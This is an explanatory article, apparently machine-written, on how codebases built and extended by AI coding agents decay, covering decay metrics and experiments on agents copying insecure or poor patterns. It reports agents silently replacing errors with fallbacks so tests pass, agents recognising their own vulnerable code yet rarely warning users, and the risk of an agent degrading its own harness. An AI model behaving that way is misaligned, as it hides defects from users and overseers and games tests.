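# Design decay in codebases that AI coding agents build and maintain

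## What design decay is and what the claim about agents says

Design decay is when a codebase, the full set of files that make up a piece of software, becomes harder to change correctly as changes accumulate. Programmers have complained of it for half a century, calling it rising entropy, software aging or technical debt. The subject has come back because of coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they judge a task done. Google says agents write 75% of its new code, according to Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, so agents increasingly have to extend code that agents wrote. The worry is that agents take shortcuts, that later agents copy the shortcuts as if they were deliberate design, and that every new change gets harder as a result.

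Design decay could happen in a single function. Suppose a Python function looks up a setting on an object, and the program stops with an error if the setting is missing. An agent rewrites the function to use `getattr` with `None`, an empty value, as the fallback, so the program now keeps running when the setting is missing. All the tests pass because none of them covers that case. A week later, somebody asks the agent for a new feature that calls this function. The agent has no record of the earlier session, and a missing setting looks normal in the code, so it writes the new feature to accept `None` as well, even though nobody decided that the setting was optional.

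The second half of that story is invented, but Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found agents making this kind of substitution where the human version would have raised an error. They then gave an agent a follow-on task that built on the altered code. Among the failed follow-on tasks they examined, the agent left the altered behaviour unchanged in 85.9% of cases and rewrote the function in 6.9%. A second language model classified these cases and attributed the failing test to the shortcut in only about a fifth of them.

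### Agents, repositories and tests

The model inside a coding agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) lists the harness's parts as the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), the tools, and the management of the model's context. Context is the text the model receives as input for its next step. When the agent opens a file or runs a command, the output goes into the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

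A repository holds a software project's files and the history of every change to them. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version of the project, which lets other people or agents review them first. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the software and compare the results with the expected ones. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks behaviour that used to work, and they catch regressions by rerunning the old tests after each change. These tests check what the software does, but they give little indication of whether the next person will be able to change it.

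An agent's memory of a project is mostly the repository. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering*, an engineer's account of an OpenAI product whose code was written entirely by agents, that whatever an agent cannot reach in its context while running "effectively doesn't exist". The agent does not know about a decision the team made in a chat thread, just as someone who joined three months later would not.

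Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) built this forgetting into their benchmark, *SlopCodeBench*. It has 36 programming problems, each a series of checkpoints that add new requirements to the same program. At each checkpoint, the agent gets only the new requirement and its previous code, without the earlier conversation. In a problem called *forge*, Claude Opus 4.7 started out with Python's standard parser for command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the main function had grown from 38 lines to 240. The agent had replaced the parser with a hand-written loop and given each of seven options its own copy of the same pair of branches, instead of moving the repeated logic into a shared helper.

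### Human code decays too

The best-known name for design decay, technical debt, comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a product for managing short-term securities that a small team had grown step by step from a prototype. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team soon pays it back with a rewrite, and every minute that people spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. People now use the term for the extra work that a change causes later because of the way it met an immediate need. Cunningham's team was well placed to repay its debt because every member had at least a general knowledge of all four megabytes or so of source code, and the team had rewritten the mature parts many times.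 A fresh agent session starts with no such knowledge.

Lehman studied the same problem by measurement. Data from a 1968 study of programming at IBM led to an analysis of how the company's operating system OS/360 had grown and then, over some twenty years, to eight "laws of software evolution". *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) sets out all eight. They apply to software that does a job in the real world. Such a program must keep adapting or it becomes progressively less satisfactory, and its complexity rises as it changes unless somebody works to contain it. The 1974 wording, reprinted in the survey *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (2013), referred to entropy instead of complexity and described the changes as continuing until a replacement became cheaper. Lehman's explanation is that each adaptation adds connections between parts of the system in no particular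 pattern, and untangling them takes effort away from new functions. Growth therefore slows with age whether or not the team tidies up.

Critics objected that "law" was too strong a word for what might be the habits of one company, or of human programmers generally. Lehman replied that data from several other sources had not contradicted the laws, but conceded that even the best case had only about twenty data points. If the laws do describe human habits, they may not apply to code written by AI agents.

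*Software Aging*, a 1994 talk by Parnas, gives the account that best fits the `getattr` story. Software ages when its owners fail to update it, but it also ages through what Parnas called "ignorant surgery", in which people who don't know the original designer's concept, usually a simple one, make changes that contradict it. From then on, a reader has to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After enough of these changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. Further changes take longer and are more likely to introduce bugs. Parnas also mentioned projects from the industry's early years in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error, so fixing bugs increased their number.

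These arguments still rested mostly on experience. In 2001, *Does Code Decay?*, by Eick, Graves and colleagues, tested them on more than fifteen years of changes to the software for a telephone switching system, which had about 100 million lines of source code and more than 10,000 developers. The paper calls code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, as judged by effort, elapsed time and the quality of the result, so correct code can still be decayed. In one subsystem of about 2,500 files, the chance of a change touching more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. Developers had once changed two groups of modules separately, but the groups gradually became indistinguishable in the pattern of changes. Large, recent changes predicted where faults would appear, and once the model included them, the size and complexity of the code did not improve the prediction.

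Their conclusion was cautious, because some of the wider spread of changes could reflect a bigger system, and the link from decay to working hours rested on only 54 features. They did not find dramatic, widespread decay, and developers could still add features to the successful fifteen-year-old product. The study is a useful benchmark for the current argument because it shows that decay was measurable but slow in a large human project with formal inspections and tests.

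### Why agents might be different

Human code decays too, so finding a messy codebase written by agents does not settle much. The disagreement is about how fast the mess builds up and what causes it. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, a working developer's complaint, says that agents' codebases get as messy within weeks as large companies' codebases do over years. Part of the argument is that a person can write only so much bad code in a day, and usually stops to fix some of it when it becomes painful to work with. A group of agents working without review has neither limit. Lehman had similarly described human projects as feedback systems in which organisational checks keep the rate of work roughly constant.

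The other part concerns what an agent can find. An agent searches the codebase for the code it needs to change or reuse, and in Zechner's account, the larger the codebase, the more that search misses. An agent that misses an existing function writes a second one, which makes the codebase larger and less consistent, so the next search misses more. If this feedback loop operates as described, decay would cause further decay. But Zechner calls the evidence anecdotal, and one objection is that agents also make cleanup easy. Lehman's law has always made an exception for systems that somebody cleans up. Whether agents do that cleanup, unprompted or when told to, is an empirical question.

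### Four claims in one

The statement "agent code decays" combines at least four claims. Any of them could be true while the others are false, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that agent code is worse at the outset, before anybody extends it. Orlanski and colleagues compared agent code with 473 human-written Python repositories, but their results don't test this claim directly. Their agent averages include late checkpoints as well as early ones, so they mix how bad the code was at first with how much worse it became. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match patterns of wasteful code, averaged 0.44 in agent code and 0.19 in the human repositories. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions, averaged 0.68 in agent code and 0.34 in the human repositories.

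The claim about trend is that agent code deteriorates with each change. Structural erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human repositories, and the agents' average rise per step was about five times the human median. The fivefold figure is rough because each agent step is a checkpoint that adds a whole new feature, while each human step is a commit, which can be any size. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid wasteful code, the programs started out cleaner but for the most part deteriorated at about the same rate, so the level can improve without much change in the trend.

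The claim that decay compounds is stronger than the claim that it increases over time. It means that decay already in the code makes later decay faster or harder to deal with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program starts with 10 defects. If each change adds one defect, the program has 10 + n defects after n changes. If each change increases the number of defects by 10%, the growth compounds and the program has 10 × 1.1ⁿ.

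| Changes | One defect added per change | 10% added per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 7 | 17 | 19 |
| 20 | 30 | 67 |
| 40 | 50 | 453 |

After one change the two are identical. After seven, the most extensions any problem in *SlopCodeBench* allows, they differ by two defects, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. After 20 changes the difference is obvious. Short experiments are therefore poor at distinguishing compounding from simple accumulation, and Patel and colleagues state that their two-step design cannot test for compounding.

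Whether defects grow by a fixed number or by a percentage also changes what a team should do. If each change adds one defect, removing one per change keeps the total constant, however long the team waited before starting. If defects grow by 10% per change, removing one per change is enough at 10 defects, but at 67 the team must remove nearly seven per change to keep the total from rising. Lopopolo assumes percentage growth in comparing technical debt to a high-interest loan that is best paid down continuously.

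A curve that bends upward would not prove compounding either. Eick and colleagues pointed out that changes can get harder because people ask for harder things, and a growing program has more places for defects whatever its condition. A cleaner test keeps the next task the same and varies only the state of the code the agent starts from. Sun and colleagues did this for security flaws. When they asked agents to explain the vulnerable code they had written, the agents attributed it to following code elsewhere in the codebase in 76.5% of cases, a mechanism that could produce compounding. The comparison between starting points is stronger evidence, though, because a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence by itself.

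The last claim is that an agent does worse when it builds on its own code than on equivalent human code. Patel and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same follow-on task on two versions of a program, one with a human-written part and one with an agent-written part that passed the same tests. In 12 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark, agents resolved fewer tasks when they started from agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The usual measures of the starting code's complexity and size did not explain the gap. So code that looks no worse can still be harder to build on, and code that looks worse may be no harder. A penalty for agent authorship does not imply that decay compounds, because the penalty might stay constant. Decay could also compound without such a penalty, if agents make any decayed code worse, whoever wrote it.

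### Two meanings of an agent's "own codebase"

The phrase "its own codebase" is ambiguous, but it usually means a project that the agent wrote. One example is the OpenAI product Lopopolo describes, where engineers wrote no code by hand and the repository reached about a million lines in five months. The experiments by Orlanski, Patel, Sun and their colleagues all concern either such projects or code that agents added to other people's projects.

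The codebase can also be the source code of the agent itself. A harness is ordinary software, and an agent can edit it like any other. *L3M* (2026) presents a harness for agents that extend and improve themselves. An agent that makes a mess of an accounting program still works as well as before, but if it damages its own search tool so that the tool skips some files, every later change on every project suffers, including changes meant to repair the tool. This is a second way decay could compound, and it doesn't require agents to copy bad patterns. The *L3M* harness partly prevents this by keeping its records of what each agent may do in a directory that the agent can neither read nor write.

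## How decay is measured

Eick and colleagues called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be. The direct way to measure this is to have someone make a change, then record whether they succeeded and how long it took. That is slow and expensive, so most studies count something in the code instead and assume that it makes change harder. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 studies of how software structure degrades and found 357 metrics. Structural metrics, such as size, complexity and the links between modules, appeared in 92.3% of the studies. Only 12% analysed a project's history, although decay happens over time. Language models did much of the sorting, and in a sample that people checked, each model had extracted the metrics correctly only about three-quarters of the time. The counts are therefore rough, but the imbalance is too large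 for such errors to explain.

### Size and complexity

The simplest measure is the number of lines of code. It works in any language, but it gives a long list of settings the same score as tangled logic of equal length.

Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. Three `if` statements give a score of 4 whether they are in a row or nested inside each other, although most people find the nested version harder to follow. Cognitive complexity adds an extra point for each level of nesting, so three in a row score 3 and three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both measures are calculated one function at a time, so they don't capture problems between functions, such as two modules that always have to change together.

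They also miss the `getattr` shortcut from the earlier example. Replacing an error with a silent `None` adds no lines, branches or duplicated code, so every measure above stays the same.

Orlanski and colleagues combined size and complexity in *SlopCodeBench*. They gave each function a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

SLOC is the function's number of source lines, and the square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Structural erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10:

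structural erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

They took the cutoff of 10 from Radon, a popular code analysis tool.

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. It also has four functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each, so each has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20. The total mass is 200, so structural erosion is 120 ÷ 200 = 0.60. The table shows the score after different next steps.

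| Next step | Mass above the cutoff | Total mass | Structural erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 200 | 0.60 |
| Patch new logic into the big function, which grows to CC 15 and 144 lines | 180 | 260 | 0.69 |
| Put the new logic in a fifth small function | 120 | 220 | 0.55 |
| Add nothing, but split the big function into two of 50 lines, with CC 6 and CC 7 | 0 | 172 | 0 |

Patching the big function raises the score and writing a separate function lowers it, as intended. Splitting the big function shows the weakness of the cutoff, because structural erosion drops to zero even though all 11 of the function's branches and 86% of the mass are still in the program. The split might be a real improvement if each half does its own job. But the score would also be zero if the agent simply cut the function at line 50 and passed a dozen variables between the halves, in which case the next person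 would still have to read both halves and would also have to keep track of those variables.

The cutoff can also exaggerate a minor change in a small program. If the big function had started with a CC of 10, erosion would have been zero, and one extra `if` would have raised it to 0.58.

### Clones, smells and warnings

Verbosity, the other *SlopCodeBench* metric, covers wasted code:

verbosity = lines that are flagged or cloned ÷ all lines

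Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged or cloned. The flags come from 137 rules for AST-Grep, a tool that searches code by its grammatical structure. A clone is a stretch of code that duplicates the structure of another stretch. A line that is both flagged and cloned counts once. If a program has 200 lines, of which 40 are flagged, 50 are cloned and 10 are both, its verbosity is (40 + 50 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.40.

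Orlanski and colleagues wrote the rules to catch wasteful patterns in agents' code, drawing on examples they had observed, general best practice and complaints on social media. This probably exaggerates the gap between agent and human code, because the rules are less likely to cover wasteful habits that are more common among people. The half of the metric that measures cloned code does not have this bias.

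Clones, or duplicated pieces of code, are considered harmful because a programmer who fixes a bug in one copy has to remember to fix the others. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) describes mixed evidence for this. One study it reviews found that only 36% of duplicated code needed to change consistently. In another, clones that developers had changed inconsistently contained more faults than average in Java and C# systems, but not in a COBOL system. A clone count gives equal weight to copies that must change together and copies that can safely diverge.

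Clones are one kind of code smell, a surface sign that the design may be bad. For example, a God Class has too many responsibilities, and a method with Feature Envy uses another class's data more than its own. Detection tools turn these descriptions into thresholds, which often differ between tools for the same smell. Static-analysis tools such as SonarQube also read code without running it, and they warn about every line that breaks one of their rules. The warnings in any project can be counted within minutes, but the total mixes trivial problems with serious ones.

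Architectural smells concern the way modules depend on each other. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used a tool called Arcan to detect four of them in Java projects:

- A cyclic dependency is a chain of packages that leads back to where it started, so that none of them can stand alone.
- An unstable dependency is a package that relies on one less stable than itself. A package's instability is the share of its dependency links that point outward, to packages it relies on.
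- A hub-like dependency is a component that many others rely on and that itself relies on many others.
- A God Component is an oversized package with too many responsibilities.

A total across the four smells is not very informative because it mostly counts cyclic dependencies. The projects averaged 333 of these and fewer than 10 of each of the other smells. Warnings in the code also can't substitute for a measure of architectural smells. Larsen and Moghaddam cite Esposito and colleagues' earlier finding that 33.8% of static-analysis warnings never occur together with any architectural smell. A project can have thousands of warnings but well-separated modules, or the reverse.

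### The denominator problem

Big projects have more smells than small ones, so researchers often divide the number of smells by project size. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026), for example, counts 30 types of smell per thousand lines of code. This makes sense for comparing two projects of different sizes, but it can mislead when comparing a project with a later version of itself.

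Smell density falls whenever the code grows by a larger percentage than the number of smells, even if nobody fixes any. For example, a project with 100 smells in 50,000 lines has 2.0 smells per thousand lines. If six months later it has 110 smells in 62,500 lines, its density has fallen 12% to 1.76, although it has 10% more smells. Larsen and Moghaddam found that this effect caused a drop in smell density after Java projects adopted agents.

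The problem is especially awkward for agents because the extra code may itself be part of the decay. If an agent pastes a second copy of a clean 5,000-line module into a project, smell density falls but the project gets worse. If the 12,500 new lines do something useful, though, 10 extra smells may be acceptable. Smell density can't distinguish these cases, so a study should at least report the number of smells and the number of lines separately.

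Verbosity and structural erosion are also ratios. In the worked example, adding a fifth small function lowered erosion from 0.60 to 0.55, though the big function hadn't changed. Adding ten more would lower it to 0.29 without making the big function any easier to work on.

### Do the metrics predict effort?

A metric is only useful as a sign of decay if a bad score means that later work takes longer or goes wrong more often. Sjøberg and colleagues tested this for code smells on four versions of a web-based information system. Four companies had each built one to the same specification, mostly in Java, and all four versions needed adapting when their platform changed. The researchers hired six professional developers, who each did the same three maintenance tasks on two of the systems. A plug-in recorded how long they spent on every file.

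Once the researchers held file size and the number of revisions constant, none of the 12 smells was associated with extra effort. One, in which a class doesn't use what it inherits from its parent class, was associated with less. Without those controls, files with Feature Envy or a God Class took longer, but files with smells were also about twice as long as files without. The full statistical model explained 58% of the variation in effort with or without the smells. A model with file size alone explained 38%, and one with all 12 smells but not file size explained 36%. Both also accounted for differences between developers, systems and rounds.

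Sjøberg and colleagues held the number of revisions constant, treating it as a sign of how well a developer had done the task. This choice is questionable, because if a smell leads people to revise a file more often, the adjustment removes part of the smell's effect on effort. With only file size held constant, Feature Envy was still associated with more effort, but weakly (p = 0.04, in a test of 12 smells at once).

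A more serious limit for studying decay is that these tasks were the first major changes since the systems went live. The paper says that the code had not had time to decay, so smells might cause problems only after several rounds of maintenance. The systems were also small, at 5,000 to 27,000 lines of Java each.

Soh, Yamashita and colleagues (2016), in *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?*, reanalyzed the same data and split the time into reading, searching, editing and navigating. Smells affected editing and navigating more than file size did, while file size mattered more for reading and searching. The size of the change mattered more than either in all four activities. The study is not an independent replication because it uses the same six developers.

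The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which analysed 39 commercial codebases. It found that resolving an issue took 124% longer on average in low-quality code than in high-quality code, and that the low-quality code had 15 times as many defects. It measured quality with Code Health, a score from 1 to 10 that combines several code smells and other signs of complexity. Code Health belongs to CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis. Tornhill works there, the codebases came from its customers, and the paper does not disclose how they were selected. The study is also observational, so hard problems may have caused both the messy code and the slow fixes.

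To show that Code Health captures more than size, Tornhill and Borg compared how strongly the score and the number of lines added correlated with the time taken to resolve issues. The correlations were −0.58 for Code Health and 0.13 for lines added. This is a weaker test than putting size and quality in the same model, as Sjøberg and colleagues did, but the gap in resolution time is large, and a broad score might detect something that 12 separate smells do not. Plain warning counts have less support. Tornhill and Borg cite a study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues that found no evidence that SonarQube violations affect how long an issue takes.

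*U Owns the Code That Changes* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023), a follow-up study of 40 commercial repositories, found that in low-quality code, developers who owned little of it needed 45% more time for small changes and 93% more for large ones. If the effect carries over to agents, low-quality code would slow them too, since a fresh session has no memory of writing any of it.

In *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt*, Jaspan and Green (2023) tested whether 117 metrics could predict how Google's engineers answered a quarterly survey about which kinds of technical debt had slowed them down. The study covered degraded code, missing expertise and unfinished migrations. No single metric explained even 1% of the variation in the answers. A model that combined all the metrics was right more than 80% of the time when it flagged a problem, but it found only 10% to 25% of the problems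 that engineers reported.

*SlopCodeBench* similarly found that structural erosion at one checkpoint was a poor predictor of how an agent would do at the next. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the share of tests passed and 0.17 with cost, while the number of lines had a correlation of 0.50 with cost. Other cutoffs and ways of counting length made little difference. Patel and colleagues also found that the usual static measures did not explain why agents did worse on agent-written code. A bad erosion score is therefore a fair description of how a program looks but weak evidence that the next change will fail.

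### Churn and the outcome itself

Churn is the number of lines that a change adds, deletes or modifies, and researchers often use it to estimate effort when they have no record of hours. Sjøberg and colleagues had such a record, and found that churn had a correlation of 0.59 with the time spent on the files that developers modified. They concluded that churn may be a reasonable substitute for effort, except for bug fixes, where an earlier study had found a correlation of only 0.36. Both figures come from human developers. An agent can rewrite a thousand-line file in minutes, so its churn may have little to do with how hard the task was. The number of files that each change touches, which Eick and colleagues tracked, is probably more informative, but a trend only shows over a long history.

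The outcome measure is whether the next task gets done, and how much time or money it takes. Benchmarks report it as the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final code passes the required tests. This measure comes closest to what decay means. It would detect the `getattr` shortcut, which the static measures miss, but only if the next task involves a missing setting. With a different next task, the code would look healthy despite the shortcut.

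The result also depends on which model does the task. A stronger model may succeed in messy code where a weaker one fails, so a steady resolve rate can hide growing difficulty unless the study also reports cost.

Outcome measures also need a baseline, because later tasks may be harder. Patel and colleagues solved this by giving an agent the same task on two versions of a program. This takes far more work than running a tool over a repository, which helps explain why most studies stick to static metrics.

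### Erosion needs a record of the intended design

Jaspan and Green suggest that their metrics did so badly because engineers judge technical debt by comparing the system with a better version they have in mind, which isn't in the code. Their example is a codebase written entirely in Python 2. It has no debt as long as Python 2 does everything the team needs and nobody presses them to move. Once Python 3 becomes the preferred version, the team has a migration to do, although the code hasn't changed. A metric computed only from the code would have the same value before and after.

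Architectural erosion is the growing gap between a system's intended structure and its actual one, so measuring it requires knowing the intended design. Tools for measuring the gap have existed for decades. With a reflexion model, a team writes down its high-level design, and a program lists where the source code agrees with it and where it differs. The hard part is getting the design. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey of 395 developers whose architecture documents were mostly incomplete, informal and out of date, and who seldom checked their code against them. Larsen and Moghaddam measured architectural smells because intended designs are not available for large numbers of open-source projects.

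Some researchers reconstruct the architecture from the code. Tools for this appear in 36.3% of the studies that Ahmad and colleagues reviewed. Reconstruction can show how the structure changed between two versions, but it can't show whether either version is what the team wanted, because the recovered architecture describes the code as it is, including any erosion.

Developers now have a new reason to write their designs down, because coding agents load context files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. These files sometimes contain rules about which part of a program may import which. Ghimire and Damian searched the context files of 3,346 open-source projects for rules that a program could check, and found 184 in 115 projects. Of these rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when developers wrote them, usually by older code, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Such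 a rule describes what the team hopes the system will become. If the code never followed it, the violation is debt but not erosion.

Checking whether code follows written rules still takes human judgement. The researchers' program flagged 51 rules as broken from the start, but a manual review rejected 18 of those flags, mostly because the program's version of the rule did not match the written one.

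Researchers can also decide on the intended design themselves. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 small C++ projects, each with ordinary tests and a hidden check on the structure of the solution. In one task, an agent has to extend an addition function to more types of number, one step at a time. Of the 23 combinations of model and setup, 17 produced a separate copy of the function for each type. Every copy worked, but the check required a single general version, so that the next type would need no new code. Across all the projects, 64 of 483 attempts passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check.

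Unlike smell counts, checks like these measure how far code is from an intended design. But each check is only as good as its author's opinion of the right design, and a C++ programmer could reasonably be happy with four one-line functions.

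## Experiments on how agents treat the code they find

A developer who finds a strange piece of code can ask a colleague whether it is strange for a reason. An agent usually has nobody to ask, and the argument that agents spread bad code starts there:

1. As in the `getattr` example, a new session has only the repository to go on, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, point out that existing code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why.
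2. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with GitHub's Copilot, in which a secure or vulnerable example function in the prompt changed how secure the completed code was.
3. Training gives agents little reason to question what they find. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper about agents that persist with impossible tasks, notes that developers train coding agents partly by rewarding patches that pass a task's tests. A copied workaround earns that reward as long as the tests pass.

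Following existing code is usually the right thing to do, and most reviewers would complain if an agent ignored it. We would expect this to cause decay only if agents follow bad code about as readily as good code. In that case, we would also expect an agent to write worse code for the same task when the surrounding code is worse, to leave existing mistakes alone, and to call existing functions instead of writing new ones. There is strong evidence that agents copy some kinds of code and mixed evidence that they leave mistakes alone, but most of the evidence is against the prediction that they reuse existing functions.

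### Copying security flaws

Sun and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the repository. In one set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application in a folder beside up to five finished ones, which the new application did not need. Each finished application had a secure and an insecure version, and both worked correctly. The researchers measured the share of new applications that passed every functional test and withstood a fixed set of attacks. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure neighbours lowered this share by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three models, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points.

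A gap of 7.8 points is modest, but the agents didn't need to look at the neighbouring code. The effect was much larger when they had to read the surrounding code. For 20 tasks in five real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed a section of code that had once contained a memory-safety bug, such as a missing check on input length, and had an agent write the missing section from a description of what it should do. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the safety check or lacked it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the check when a similar file had one and left it out when the file didn't. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

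The 35.4-point gap is probably larger than it would be in everyday work, because the researchers only used tasks with closely similar code nearby, so the agent always had something to copy. They also had no neutral version of these projects to compare with, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. In the web applications, where they could separate the two, the help was slightly larger than the harm.

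The agents copied specific flaws rather than becoming careless in general. When the surrounding code had flaws of a kind that the new application could not have, the effect was small and inconsistent, even though the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. When the researchers asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the exact bug in 69.9% of cases. But they rarely warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, and GPT-6 Astra for none.

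Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the model. When agents were warned against copying bugs or given a general reminder about security, the gap was still between 11 and 32 points. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so it seems to have made agents warier of all existing code instead of better at telling good code from bad.

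When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, going from one insecure neighbour to five increased the harm in all three models. This result matters most for whether decay compounds, because each copied flaw could give later sessions another example to copy. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility, but they tested only a single step, so they did not observe the cycle.

### Copying design choices

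Zhu, Xu and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in ordinary design choices. They wrote a small Python web service with six endpoints (addresses where it accepts requests), three for tasks and three for projects, and asked agents to add another for tasks. The new code involved six choices, each with two options that would pass the tests, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When the service had no existing endpoints, four agents made the same choices as each other in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite choices, the agents switched to match them in 359 of 360 runs.

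The second figure overstates the influence of existing code, because the prompt told the agents to follow that code's conventions. But the researchers also rewrote parts of four open-source projects and gave the agents working on them no guidance about which pattern to use. Among the working solutions that the researchers could classify, the agents matched the error handling of the code nearest to their task in all 945 cases and its response format in 355 of 417.

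The location of existing examples mattered more than their number. Agents used the less usual form for a new task endpoint in 96% of runs when all three existing task endpoints used it, but in 4% when the three project endpoints used it instead. They adopted it in 21% of runs when only one of the three task endpoints used it, and in 49% when two did. In one case, moving the same two examples to different task files changed adoption from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15. A workaround is therefore most likely to spread within the same part of the codebase, and a single workaround spreads much less readily than an established pattern. This should slow decay at first, though each new copy in the same part makes the next one more likely.

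Agents did not always follow existing code, either. In 59 of 60 runs, they followed a written rule that stated the new form and said it took precedence, even though six existing endpoints contradicted it. When shown an example of the new form without a rule, they used that form in only 38 of 60 runs. In the open-source projects, a rule in the agent's context file raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

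Context files could therefore supply the reasons that code leaves out, provided they are accurate. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in context files and estimated that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the files that introduce a project to human readers. Developers fixed 61% of the mentions that went out of date when code moved, mostly in the same commit as the move.

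The rules about which parts of a program may import which others are less reliable, because the code already broke some of these rules when developers wrote them down. An agent in such a project reads a rule and then finds code that breaks it. Ghimire and Damian compared 7,480 commits to see whether agents broke such rules more often. Among commits with visible traces of an agent, 0.29% broke a rule, compared with 0.16% of other commits. There were only 14 violations in total, and the difference is not statistically significant.

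### Copying bad architecture

None of these results shows that agents copy bad architecture. Both options in each of Zhu, Xu and colleagues' pairs were acceptable, so an agent that matched the surrounding code was following good practice. One pair comes close to testing whether agents copy worse designs. With no example to follow, agents used a lookup table to turn a task's priority into a label in 59 of 60 runs. When every existing endpoint used a chain of `if` statements for this, none of the 60 runs used a table. The chain has higher cyclomatic complexity because it adds a branch for every label, but few reviewers would object to it with only a handful of labels.

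Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built clean and messy versions of each of six repositories, with the same behavior in both, for *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, a study from SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube. For three repositories, agents made clean code messy by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into their callers. For the other three, agents cleaned up messy code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then did each of 33 tasks ten times on each version.

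The agent passed nearly the same share of hidden tests on the clean versions (91.3%) as on the messy ones (92.1%). On clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. However, on 11 of the 27 main tasks it read more tokens on the clean version. Messy code therefore took the agent slightly more effort overall, at least over a single task. Trivedi and Schmitt did not measure whether the agent's own additions were messier in the messy repositories.

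A direct test would use pairs like theirs, where only one version has a circular dependency or an overgrown class, and count the smells in the code that agents add to each. Without such a test, the evidence consists mainly of individual cases and first-hand accounts. Patel and colleagues describe an agent that reused its own defect in the python_unidiff project, and Lopopolo reports that OpenAI's agents copied weak patterns already in the repository.

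### Developers do it too

Human developers also write worse code when the surrounding code is bad. Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, named after the criminological idea that visible disorder leads to more disorder. They used two small Java systems, one for booking rooms and one for commuter tickets. Each had a clean version and a bad version, with poor variable names and duplicated logic wherever the researchers could fit them. They asked 29 developers to each extend the clean version of one system and the bad version of the other, but seven submitted only one task.

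Levén and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten years' experience was 102% more likely to duplicate logic in the bad version and 458% more likely to give a new variable an uninformative name. Experience made little difference. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because they come from 51 submissions by volunteers, recruited largely through the researchers' own networks and local companies in Gothenburg, but the statistical intervals excluded zero.

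The developers seem to have recognized poor quality, much like the agents that could identify their own security bugs. They rated the bad systems lower, and those who duplicated the validation logic tended to rate their own solutions lower.

Developers and agents may also respond differently to bad code. In the bad versions, developers introduced more SonarQube issues of kinds that the researchers had not planted, which looks like a general drop in care. Sun and colleagues' agents mostly copied the particular flaw in front of them. The comparison is loose, because one study concerns security and the other style. If the difference holds, a team that wants to protect its code from agents would gain more by removing the specific patterns it doesn't want copied than by tidying up other things.

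### Leaving wrong code in place

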